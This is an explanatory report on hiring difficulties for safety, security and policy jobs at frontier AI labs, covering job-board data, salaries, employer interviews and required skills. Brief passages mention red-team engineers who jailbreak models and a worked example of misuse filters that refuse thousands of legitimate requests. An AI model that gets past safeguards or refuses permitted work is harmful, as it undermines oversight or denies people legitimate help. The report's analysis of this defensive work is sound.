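# Why frontier AI labs struggle to hire for safety and governance roles, and which skills they most need

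## The jobs labs are trying to fill, and how the difficulty is measured

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Much of their technical work is capabilities work, which is research and engineering to make models more powerful. The labs also employ people in safety roles, who try to find, reduce or guard against harm from the models, and in governance roles, who set or apply rules for AI, either inside the company (safety policies, risk reports, compliance) or in dealings with governments. Some of this safety and governance work is experimental science, some is close to accountancy, and one current job consists largely of managing data centre security in person.

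The labs seem to have trouble filling these jobs, and there are four main explanations. Perhaps too few people have the necessary experience. Perhaps plenty of people want to do the work, but their training programmes prepare them for different jobs. Other employers, or the labs' own capabilities teams, may make better offers. And some suitable people refuse to work at a frontier lab, or join one and leave. Choosing between these explanations would be much easier if the labs routinely published how many people apply for each job, get an offer and accept it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on job advertisements. Much of the other evidence comes from nonprofits, independent evaluators and government institutes that hire from the same pool of people, and their experience may not match that of the labs.

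### The families of jobs

Outsiders tend to think first of the safety research jobs. Safety researchers study how models go wrong and how to prevent it, usually by experiment. Anthropic, for example, advertises for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments" on the behaviour of powerful systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role is on a team that studies misalignment (roughly, a model acting against what its developers or users intend) well before it can do damage, partly by building realistic demonstrations of the worst cases.

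Implementation roles put protective measures into the models and products that a company ships. MATS Research, an organisation that trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed employers in late 2025 and reported that frontier labs treat this as a separate job from research. The work is difficult because an engineer who makes a model produce less harmful text must not also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right, and nobody can study these trade-offs properly without access to the company's production systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* is a current example, on a team whose aim is "precisely implementing robust, safe behavior in AI models". The advertised job also includes a broad range of new research, so implementation and research roles are not fully separate in practice.

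Another family of jobs covers evaluation and risk reporting. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The results go into documents such as the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role combines measurement with training. The team wants to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) less likely to cause severe accidents while keeping them useful. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role is on the Preparedness team, which monitors dangerous capabilities and keeps safeguards on pace with them. A single hire may therefore work across two or three families.

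People in misuse prevention decide what a model should refuse to help with, and build the systems that detect attempts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), posted in September, covers weapons from firearms to autonomous systems that pick and attack targets without human authorisation. That job is awkward because the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that much of what a civilian engineer legitimately needs would also help someone build a weapon. The person hired has to set a boundary between civilian and weapons uses that engineers can implement and enforcement staff can apply.

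Information security staff protect a lab's models, software and data from theft and intrusion. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page by the job-tracking service FirstIn, listed an opening at OpenAI for a Security Engineer, Application Security, in August 2026. Physical security is a related and growing line of work. Anthropic's *Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations* (2026) offers $290,000 to $365,000 a year to someone who will know each site in the north-eastern United States, its guards and its local emergency services.

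Compliance staff show that a company keeps its commitments to regulators and customers. Anthropic's *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) role (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance) pays $255,000 to $270,000 and involves helping to run quarterly audits against security, health-data and AI-management standards. Similar jobs exist in banking and cloud computing, but this team is unusual in wanting Anthropic's own model, Claude, to test the company's controls continuously, with people supervising.

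Some policy staff deal with legislators and regulators, while others write the rules for the company's own products and study their effects. OpenAI's *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* is in the second group. It is a senior post for a social scientist who will use production data and experiments to measure how AI affects well-being, learning and decision-making. The job requires few of the skills needed to negotiate over a bill, although both kinds of work might be counted as "policy" vacancies.

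### What one job board shows

The largest count of this kind comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers working on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the skills that matter most in the job. Six AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) account for 645 postings, and Anthropic alone for 253. Google's postings include jobs outside Google DeepMind.

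| Skill tag | Lab postings (645) | Share of lab postings | Share of all other postings (3,009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 314 | 48.7% | 12.3% |
| Software engineering | 253 | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| Research | 239 | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Policy | 90 | 14.0% | 26.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many postings have several tags. A fifth of the lab postings combine information security with software engineering, and 17.2% combine research with software engineering. Anthropic's large share of the postings does not seem to distort the result much, since its postings have nearly the same proportions (45.5% information security, 41.5% software engineering, 39.1% research).

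Research is the most common tag on the board as a whole, but more than three in five lab postings don't have it. The labs stand out from other employers in security hiring, with under a fifth of all postings but nearly half of those tagged information security. Among government and other public institutions, policy is the most common tag, at 54.9%, although more than half of that group's postings come from a single employer, the UK AI Security Institute.

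The table covers only the lab jobs that the board's curators chose to list, so it is not a breakdown of the labs' hiring. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that the board aims to list only roles that can contribute to a career spent reducing the largest risks from AI, and that the curators accept that they misjudge some of them. A security engineer who protects a model from thieves plausibly qualifies, while a software engineer who works on a shopping feature presumably does not. The 48.7% is therefore information security's share of the listed lab jobs. It can't be used to calculate the share of security staff among the people OpenAI or Anthropic hires, and it could change if the curators' judgment changed, even if the labs' hiring did not.

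Postings are also an imperfect count of jobs. One advertisement can lead to several hires, and a company can advertise the same vacancy twice. Closed hiring rounds never appear on the board. Senior jobs are probably the worst covered, because employers tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but often do not advertise these jobs publicly. Implementation roles may also be under-represented because, according to MATS Research, labs fill many of them with their existing engineers.

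Even a perfect count of tags would not measure how hard roles are to fill. Tags record what employers want, and an employer can want many security engineers and find them easily.

### Growth in demand

Demand for safety work is certainly rising, though the best-known figure is weakly sourced. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026, cited LinkedIn's figure that job postings related to AI safety had risen by 91% in twelve months. The report attributes the figure to LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, speaking at the company's Talent Connect conference, but it is itself a reprint from another site, so the 91% is best treated as a second-hand account of a conference talk.

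If that figure is right, growth was fast even by the standards of the field, since US postings for AI jobs of all kinds had only roughly doubled since 2023, by LinkedIn's count in August 2026. But the figure would cover every employer that advertises on LinkedIn, and "AI safety" here includes technical researchers, risk engineers, analysts and child-safety policy staff. A percentage also doesn't show how many postings there were to begin with, and a small number can double with few new jobs. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, makes a related complaint that measures of the AI workforce often lump together roles that require very different skills.

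A second measure gives a lower figure. Ladders, a careers site for jobs with six-figure pay, searched 72 million listings and found 2,529 from the first eight and a half months of 2026 that paid at least $100,000 and required experience in AI ethics. That was 36% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Royle (2026), in *The hottest new job pays over $200k to stop AI*. Growth was fastest in finance and insurance, from 104 listings to 238. Of 5,613 postings that mentioned AI ethics, only two had the title "AI ethicist". Ladders' founder told Royle that companies are hiring compliance directors, risk managers and engineers and adding the supervision of AI to their duties. The count covers employers of all kinds, with no separate figure for frontier labs.

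The 80,000 Hours job board tracks the labs more closely, but its data are older. It posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%, some of which may reflect its staff getting better at finding jobs. Over the year to early 2025, the staff saw fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind, which suggests that the labs' hiring doesn't always move together.

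### What "hard to fill" can mean

Demand for a job can grow without the job becoming hard to fill. "Hard to fill" can mean at least four things: vacancies stay open for a long time, employers have to keep raising pay, many people apply but few are hired, or candidates turn down offers. Outsiders can observe the first two in part, the third occasionally, and the fourth almost never.

Long vacancies appear to be the most direct evidence of hiring difficulty. FirstIn counted 749 open listings at OpenAI on 21 August 2026 and ranked the ten oldest. The oldest was Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training, the implementation job described above, which had been open for 3.2 years. Researcher, Alignment, had been open for 2.0 years and the application security post for 1.9. FirstIn says a job open for months usually means a high bar, the wrong pay, or candidates who keep saying no.

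Alternatively, OpenAI may never have intended to close the listing. A lab that always wants more people of a certain kind can leave one advertisement up and hire through it repeatedly. The rest of FirstIn's list suggests this. An ordinary data engineering job had been open for 2.9 years and a data infrastructure job for 2.1, and it would be odd if OpenAI had failed for nearly three years to find a single data engineer. OpenAI's robustness listing also covers both San Francisco and London, which fits a standing advertisement better than a single vacancy. There could still be a shortage, since a company might keep an advertisement up because it can never hire enough people through it. The age of the listing cannot distinguish that case from routine recruitment. FirstIn's tally of 55 jobs "filled or pulled" has the same weakness, because it counts successful hires and abandoned searches together.

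Dates on other job boards are less reliable. One board shows Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) as posted on 6 March, with pay of $350,000 to $500,000. Another shows Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), which opens with the same description of the role, as posted on 30 June, with pay of a flat $350,000. Calculations of the vacancy's length based on these two pages would differ by almost four months.

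Pay is easier to see, since the large AI companies often publish salary ranges. InternetUA lists maximum salaries of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules, $239,000 for a child-safety policy strategist at Google and $209,000 for a programme manager at Meta. Actual earnings can be well below or above these figures. Google, for example, adds a bonus of up to 20% and shares. A more serious problem is that high salaries alone don't show scarcity, because engineers at these companies earn a lot whatever they work on. To show scarcity, we would need to know how pay for a given safety job has changed over several years, compared with pay for a similar capabilities job at the same lab, and we can't get that from a handful of advertisements from 2026.

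Application numbers can make hiring look easier than it is. The Anthropic Fellows Program, a funded research placement for newcomers, accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to an estimate repeated in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). At exactly 2,000 applications, that would be 32 places. But a fellowship is not a permanent job, and a low acceptance rate could mean that most applicants fell short, that the programme had few places, or that the selectors could not tell who was good.

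That last possibility has become more serious across the labour market. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that each applicant was sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, while hiring worldwide was down by 30%. Many applicants now use AI to polish their applications, and in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026), Shapero describes the result as a "sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar". A lab with thousands of applications may have thousands of suitable candidates or a few dozen, and may struggle to find them in either case. The number of applications and the labs' complaints about finding people are therefore both weak evidence of whether there is a shortage.

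Data on refused offers would be the most useful evidence of why labs struggle to hire. If candidates who pass every interview regularly decline, a lack of skilled people can't fully explain the difficulty, and pay, rival employers or objections to the company must play a part. But only the lab and the candidate know about a refusal unless one of them talks, and those who talk are hardly a random sample. Some shortages leave no public trace, because a safety team that needs more people but has reached its headcount limit has no vacancy to advertise. A few large, established organisations told MATS Research that such internal limits kept them from growing when they had the capacity to do so.

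### Asking the employers

Much about this hiring is hidden, but in two studies researchers asked the people who do it. Both studies are useful mainly as guides to what employers believe.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field lacks senior people who can supervise juniors. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming for a spread of labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which helps consistency but means his sense of what mattered shaped the whole account. He describes the report as "not a quantitative study" and does not give the number of interviewees who worked at frontier labs. Most of the interviews concerned technical safety. The governance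 findings rest on fewer interviews, so they are less reliable.

MATS also has a stake in the subject because it runs a fellowship that supplies candidates to these employers. This probably matters less than it might, since the report includes criticism of fellowships, but it does affect whom MATS knows and what they are likely to tell it. The study updates one from May 2024. A reader asked how well the earlier predictions had held up, and the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked, though its general categories of researcher still seemed sound. There is therefore no track record for judging the new report's forecasts of which skills employers will want in two years.

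The second study is a 2025 survey by Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. Thirty-eight people who run AI safety organisations answered questions about whom they expected to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. The sample is larger than MATS's and the respondents are more senior, but the head of an organisation may know much less about its applicants than about its strategy.

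80,000 Hours' *Survey results* is a short newsletter for job-hunters, and it omits most of what readers would need to judge the survey. It gives no response rate, so the 38 respondents could be nearly everyone Barnes and Todd approached or a small, unusually motivated minority. It does not separate the answers by type of employer, so readers cannot tell how many managers of lab teams took part or whether they gave the same answers as the heads of nonprofits. It also does not report how many respondents gave each answer. For example, it lists Mandarin speakers among the hardest people to hire, but three respondents or thirty could have said so.

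## Technical and security skills in short supply

Employers' beliefs about their own applicants are patchy evidence, but they are specific about technical skills. MATS Research's interviewees wanted applicants with deeper machine-learning training and better engineering and communication skills. MATS Research called research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance, perhaps "the most essential and elusive" skill.

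### Research taste

Researchers show taste most clearly when they decide what to stop working on. Anthropic's Safeguards Labs team, which looks for new ways to detect misuse of Claude, wants research engineers who scope their own projects, run the experiments from start to finish, and decide when to hand an idea to a production team or "kill it and move on". A researcher without taste can run every experiment competently and still spend months on a question whose answer doesn't matter.

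Researchers seem to acquire research taste by running many experiments and arguing about the results with others in their field. This is slow, probably because it can take months to learn whether a question was worth asking, and a researcher gets through only a few such questions a year.

Taste is also hard to recognise. Employers told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether someone can do good research independently or only under close supervision. Part of the apparent shortage may therefore come from employers failing to recognise taste in candidates who have it.

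Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described two attempts at a test in an interview with Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Midway through the MATS programme, fellows write a research plan that explains which threat from AI they are addressing and how their project would reduce it. The plan counts heavily towards whether they can stay on for an extension. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), gives his applicants a task of about ten hours that requires them to form their own hypotheses. Kidd thinks this task is extremely good at finding strong people. But ten hours is a lot to ask of an applicant, and somebody has to read the results, so a lab with thousands of applications could use such a test only after rejecting most of them by cruder means.

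### Fast, reliable experiments

MATS uses three terms for researchers' different strengths, which come from a study it published in 2024. In that study, yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors create new research directions by linking experiments to theory. Amplifiers can follow the research but are most useful as managers, organisers and communicators. These types are rough sketches, and few people fit one exactly.

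In 2024, the labs' safety teams most wanted experienced Iterators. They had a backlog of experiments to run and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Demand for Connectors was low, although many aspiring ones were applying to training programmes. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas".

Experienced Iterators predict how an experiment will turn out before running it, and know what to run next as soon as computing power is available. Almost all proved themselves as engineers or academics before coming to AI safety, and a newcomer from another field may still need six months or more to catch up. Universities and coding bootcamps train many people with some of the necessary skills, but according to yams and colleagues, they don't always produce the right balance of research judgment and coding speed.

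Speed is easier to measure than reliability. The 2024 study recommended comparing candidates by their output of papers or code, controlling for quality, or by how quickly they finished the same programming test with the same score. A fast programmer would do well on these measures, but the programming test can't show whether someone checks that a surprising result isn't a bug. Haimes, who works with another organisation that trains newcomers, told Kidd that one or two former MATS participants he had met were technically strong but weaker at forming hypotheses, testing them and analysing the results. The sample is tiny, but Kidd accepted that MATS sometimes selects the wrong people. Kidd also argued that Iterators need strong research taste, which they apply within an established line of research, and are not just engineers who carry out tasks. If he is right, the shortage of Iterators is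 partly a shortage of research taste.

In late 2025, technical employers still preferred Iterators, but most of those MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS said labs were already looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

This forecast deserves some caution because the 2024 interviewees made conflicting predictions. Employers' low demand for Connectors in 2024 may also have understated how much the field as a whole needs them. Many small safety organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, and the founder wants people to carry it out. A reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

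### Building evaluations

A research engineer on Anthropic's Model Evaluations team builds the platform the company uses to measure its models' capabilities and safety, and the results inform decisions about training. Much of this work is software engineering, but deciding what a result means is a hard scientific problem, especially when the test concerns a kind of harm that has never happened. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* job, for example, is on a team that tries to detect emerging risks before there are real-world cases to learn from.

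A model's poor score on a safety evaluation is harder to interpret than the result of an ordinary software test, which has a known right answer. If a model scores badly on a test of its ability to plan a cyberattack, for example, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. An evaluator who can't tell these apart may help release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

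Outsiders can practise evaluating language models more easily than most skills, since anyone can test a public model. MATS Research found that expertise in this area can get a fellowship graduate considered for a research job at a lab. Employers therefore value the skill, but neither MATS study lists it among the main gaps, and the case that it is scarce is weaker than the case that research taste is.

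### Production code and safeguards

Almost every technical job at a lab requires strong software engineering. In 2024, yams and colleagues warned that many developers would "risk drowning" in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Employers interviewed in 2025 said candidates lack the ability to find their way around a large production codebase, quickly understand infrastructure that others built, coordinate with other teams, and judge how long a piece of code has to last. That judgment matters because code that checks every customer's request has to be cleaner than a script for a single experiment.

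Engineers usually learn this over years at companies with large shared systems. Students and fellows typically work on small projects, alone or with a few others, and rarely have to change code that hundreds of colleagues depend on. AI coding tools don't seem to have removed the need for this experience. MATS Research's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of the tools because they notice and correct poor design in the generated code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

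Implementation roles require these engineering skills and an understanding of the trade-offs between safety and usefulness. A misuse filter, which checks requests to a model and blocks the harmful ones, is a fairly simple example. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to cause harm.

| Filter (illustrative numbers) | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Legitimate requests refused, out of 999,900 |
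|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Strict, followed by a second check | about 90 | about 500 |

The lenient filter catches 80% of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests. An engineer makes it stricter, so that it catches 95% of attacks but wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests. Each day, the lab stops 15 more attacks but refuses 9,000 more legitimate requests, or 600 for each extra attack stopped. More than 99% of the strict filter's refusals are of legitimate requests, and many of these will come from biologists or security professionals, whose work looks most like misuse.

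A good engineer might avoid this trade-off by sending only the roughly 10,000 requests that the strict filter flags to a slower, more careful second check. If that check confirms 95% of the real attacks and clears 95% of the legitimate requests, the combined system catches about 90 attacks and refuses about 500 legitimate requests. That is more attacks caught and fewer legitimate requests refused than with the lenient filter, but the second check uses more computing power and delays some answers. Anthropic employs a programme manager for model launches whose job includes balancing the safety filters against computing capacity, performance and user experience.

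The right choice depends on how common attacks are, what legitimate requests look like, and how attackers change their wording once a filter starts to block them. Only the lab knows these facts. If there were 10 attacks a day instead of 100, the strict filter would turn away about 6,000 legitimate requests for each extra attack it stopped, and the lab might reasonably reject the filter.

Instead of adding a filter, the lab can train the model itself to refuse. This avoids a separate check, but the training may affect unrelated behaviour. A model trained to refuse malware requests might also refuse to write ordinary network software, or ignore part of a harmless instruction. After each change, the team has to retest coding, factual accuracy and instruction-following. A gain in safety may also disappear when another team retrains the model for a different purpose.

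MATS Research's view that outsiders can't study this work seems too strong. Anyone can download an open model, train it to refuse certain requests and measure how much worse it gets at coding. Anthropic appears to take a softer view. Its *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) role involves building misuse filters and taking work from early experiments to production, and the company asks for at least four years of relevant experience "in academia or industry". Outsiders lack practice with live traffic, adaptive attackers and the lab's own systems, but a good engineer might learn this on the job.

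Google DeepMind has been stricter in at least one case. In June, DeepMind (2026) advertised an implementation role in California and listed experience of taking research into deployment "in a frontier AI environment" as a minimum qualification. The April advertisement for the same role in London, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), did not list this as a minimum qualification. If the company applies the newer condition literally, most of the people who qualify already work at a frontier lab or somewhere very similar. Hiring on those terms can move staff between labs, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people.

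### Information security

Model weights are the numbers a lab produces by training a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so protecting them is a matter of safety as well as trade secrecy.

Some of this work is familiar security engineering applied to unusual systems. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* joins a team that designs the cryptography protecting the weights and training data. Another engineer must harden the operating systems on which the company trains its models without slowing the training down. Experience from a bank or a cloud provider probably transfers only in part, though Anthropic's claim that these environments "don't exist anywhere else in the world" is recruitment language.

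Other security work is closer to research. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* runs projects of about six months, each testing a way to defend the company against attackers as capable as a nation state. In one project, the engineer builds a mock research environment under extreme isolation and measures how much productivity the researchers lose. In another, the engineer tests whether researchers could work without touching the raw weights. These experiments are informative only if the engineer understands both how a sophisticated attacker operates and what a researcher needs to train a model, and few careers teach both. In another version of the advertisement, Anthropic mentions a project success rate of 30% and asks for "generalists with rare depth".

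Security work also requires good judgment about risk. Anthropic's *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) role requires the engineer to make a defensible estimate of an ambiguous problem's severity and likelihood, recommend whether to fix it now or accept it, and change position when the evidence changes. Anthropic asks for at least eight years of engineering experience for this job and at least seven for the Security Labs job.

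*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of published material on hiring, found significant demand for security skills but very few programmes that develop people for AI security. It also raised a doubt about starting more, because Anthropic's Mythos model may change what human security specialists do.

Some security jobs, though, are open to people without a long career. The person hired for Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) role attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic lists no minimum years of experience among the qualifications, but it does require a public body of work, such as blog posts or reports of software flaws. It also wants experience of jailbreaking models (getting past their safeguards). A talented amateur can build such a record from home, partly through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders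 to report flaws.

### Managing researchers

A research manager plans projects, coaches staff, recruits people and removes obstacles to the team's work. Anthropic has sought managers for its interpretability team who can do this alongside a research lead while keeping a deep understanding of the technical work, and who have managed highly technical teams for at least two to five years.

That combination is unusual. Several of the people interviewed in 2024 thought that researchers with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise, so a lab that promotes its best researcher may be moving a good scientist into a management job they do poorly. Kidd told Haimes that many people in Amplifier roles are former researchers who burned out on research and found they liked working with people. He also described a steep "status gradient" in AI safety towards being a researcher, which presumably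 discourages others from making the same move.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* likewise counts research managers among the hardest senior people to find, but points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Some people who now compete for research jobs might do more good as managers. They would still need management experience, and a three-month research fellowship offers little of it.

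### What the labs ask for

To check what interviewees report, the table compares nine safety and security roles from the labs' own advertisements. Anthropic last updated three of its four listings on 21 August 2026. Its fourth listing and both of OpenAI's are undated. Google DeepMind's requirements come from copies on other job boards, dated between May and July 2026. These copies include two further jobs, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) in London and *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026) in California.

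| Employer and role | Engineering or research experience | Background in AI safety or frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | Demonstrated strength, no number of years | None needed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Risk Mitigations | 4+ years of research engineering | 2+ years in AI safety |
| Anthropic, ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards | 4+ years | Concern about misuse |
| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer | Security testing and a public body of work | Experience of jailbreaking models |
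| Anthropic, Security Labs | 7+ years | Passion for AI safety |
| Anthropic, Risk Engineering | 8+ years | Passion for AI safety |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | 3 years, and work with research teams | Safety research preferred |
| DeepMind, Frontier Safety Mitigations | 5 years of software development | Work in a frontier AI environment |
| Google DeepMind, Security and Privacy | 5 years, and 2 in security and privacy | None listed |

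Of the nine job advertisements, only the one for OpenAI's Frontier Risk Mitigations role specifies a number of years of experience in AI safety. Most of the others require several years of engineering experience, and the two senior security jobs at Anthropic require the most. Nine advertisements can't represent everything the labs are looking for.

Of OpenAI's two roles, both in its Safety Systems group, the one that asks for safety experience offers lower pay. The Agent Safety role offers $380,000 to $500,000 for "strong executors with excellent judgment", and OpenAI says it welcomes people who have only recently realised that safety matters. The Frontier Risk Mitigations role asks for two years in AI safety and offers $295,000 to $445,000. If OpenAI found safety experience hardest to hire for, the second role would probably offer more. The difference may just reflect seniority, but it fits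 the view that excellent execution is scarcer than safety experience.

Some safety jobs also need people who can build the models, and capabilities teams would want the same people. For its *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role, OpenAI looks for experience in developing or scaling the architectures used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

Stated requirements are only a rough guide to who gets hired. OpenAI introduces its lists of requirements with "you might thrive in this role if", and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. Labs can also be much pickier than their job ads suggest. A three-year minimum in a Google DeepMind ad doesn't mean that someone with three years of experience has a realistic chance, and labs can't express research taste as a minimum number of years.

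### Which skill is scarcest

Employers disagree about which skills are in short supply, partly because they mean different things by "short supply". The 2024 study ranked Iterators above Amplifiers among the needs of labs' safety teams. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The job had been hard to fill, the team member said, because it required experience in a research or engineering environment, skill at managing people and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. The same person thought the study had undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's main papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them.

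MATS replied that the two views are compatible. One manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and many interviewees had asked for something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. So a team can want many more Iterators than managers and still be held back most by lacking one manager. This is a fair reply, but it also means that ranking roles by headcount is a poor way to identify what is holding a team back.

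Hiring needs also change over time. By April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had no open management jobs and was hiring research engineers and scientists instead, according to the company's *Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026) listing. The team may have found its managers and become able to take on more staff, or it may just as easily have changed its plans. Anthropic is looking for a manager elsewhere, and its *Research Manager, Biological Safety* listing is for someone to lead the engineers who build its biological evaluations and filters.

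Hiring needs also depend on the employer's size. Kidd said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff most need Amplifiers, while larger companies seek them almost as much as Iterators. A 20-person nonprofit's difficulty finding a manager is therefore weak evidence about hiring at a lab with thousands of employees, some of whom already manage engineers.

Information security is the most common skill tag on the lab jobs that 80,000 Hours advertises, but it is missing from MATS Research's list of technical gaps. MATS trains researchers and mostly interviews people who hire them, so security was unlikely to come up much. High demand, long experience requirements and a lack of training programmes suggest a shortage of security staff. However, there seem to be no comparable interviews with the people who run security at the labs, who would know whether good candidates apply.

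## Policy, legal and weapons expertise in short supply

Many governance and misuse-prevention jobs at AI labs need experience from two careers that few people have had a reason to combine. Physicists who work on nuclear safeguards rarely have experience policing a website with millions of users, and lawyers who understand legislatures can seldom judge what a language model can do. Security engineers, by contrast, can apply to a lab after working only in security.

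Such pairings quickly shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5,000 people have the right experience of weapons systems, that one in 20 of them can write precise policy, and that one in 20 understands how language models work. If the two skills are unrelated, only 12 or 13 people meet all three requirements. A lab willing to teach the machine learning can choose from 250. How hard these jobs are to fill therefore depends heavily on which half of the pairing a lab insists on, and job advertisements give some indication of that.

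### Enforcement analysts

Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The company names the particular harm in the job title, which a spokesperson said was necessary to recruit the right candidates. That seems sensible, since a specialist in radiation protection might never open an advertisement for a "trust and safety" analyst, the technology industry's name for someone who polices what users do on a platform.

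The person hired for Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) role reads real exchanges with the model and quickly decides whether a user is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt to cause harm. The analyst also documents the evidence, looks for new patterns of misuse, designs automated review systems and takes turns on call. Candidates need a degree in a physics-related or nuclear field, relevant professional experience, or both. They also need experience enforcing rules on a large platform. Anthropic prefers but does not require expertise in nuclear defence or non-proliferation.

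Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) role is almost the same job, with chemistry in place of physics. For both roles, the company is stricter about enforcement experience than about deep knowledge of weapons, presumably because analysts must handle many cases under time pressure and can pass the hardest ones to a colleague who knows more.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) role is less flexible. Candidates must already know about offensive techniques, malware or software vulnerabilities, have reviewed content or investigated abuse in large volumes, and be able to analyse data in SQL or Python. This pairing is probably easier to find than the nuclear one, because large technology companies already employ people to investigate hacking on their own platforms, while ordinary websites have not needed nuclear enforcement teams.

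### Writing a weapons policy

The more specialised colleague is probably someone like Anthropic's policy design manager for conventional weapons, who is responsible for the rules that the analysts apply. The job's four main parts show why knowledge of weapons is not enough.

The manager begins by defining which activities the model must not help with, such as designing or operating a weapon. A rule as broad as "no help with weapons" would block historians, novelists and arms-control researchers, and engineers couldn't build a filter from it. To choose the activities, the manager builds a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system, what they would want from it and how much it would help them. The manager also has to know the law on weapons and their transfer, because Anthropic wants a policy that works in many countries.

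The next task is to separate those activities from legitimate research and engineering. Suppose a user asks for software that keeps a small aircraft on course. A company that surveys crops and a person building a weapon might both want it, so the topic alone doesn't show whether the request is legitimate. The manager could consider the user's stated purpose, the rest of the conversation, or whether the company has verified the customer. None of these is reliable alone. People with bad intentions lie about their purpose, for example, and honest engineers often don't mention theirs. Someone who has built such systems will know better which details matter only for a weapon, whereas a lawyer with no engineering background would have to rely on an expert's judgment.

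The manager then turns the policy into tests. Some evaluations measure how much a model could contribute to weapons development, and others check whether the model and its filters follow the policy. A useful test set includes many requests that the policy only just allows or only just prohibits. If it contained only prohibited requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A weapons engineer may never have had to think about precision (the share of flagged requests that really are prohibited) or recall (the share of prohibited requests that the system catches), but Anthropic prefers candidates who can reason about both when the harm is rare and serious.

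Candidates must also be able to analyse weapons rigorously "using only open sources". Anthropic doesn't explain this condition, but an obvious reason is that someone from a secret programme may know exactly which request is dangerous but be legally unable to use that knowledge in a test or explain it to a colleague.

Finally, the manager writes instructions for the enforcement staff so that different analysts reach the same decision on the same case. To test a draft policy, the manager can have two analysts apply it separately to 200 cases. If they disagree about 30, and 24 of those disagreements concern one clause, the clause is probably unclear, and the manager should rewrite it with examples and repeat the test. If the disagreements are scattered, the analysts may need more technical training. The manager also handles the hardest live cases, which often expose gaps in the original definition,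 so the policy needs continual revision.

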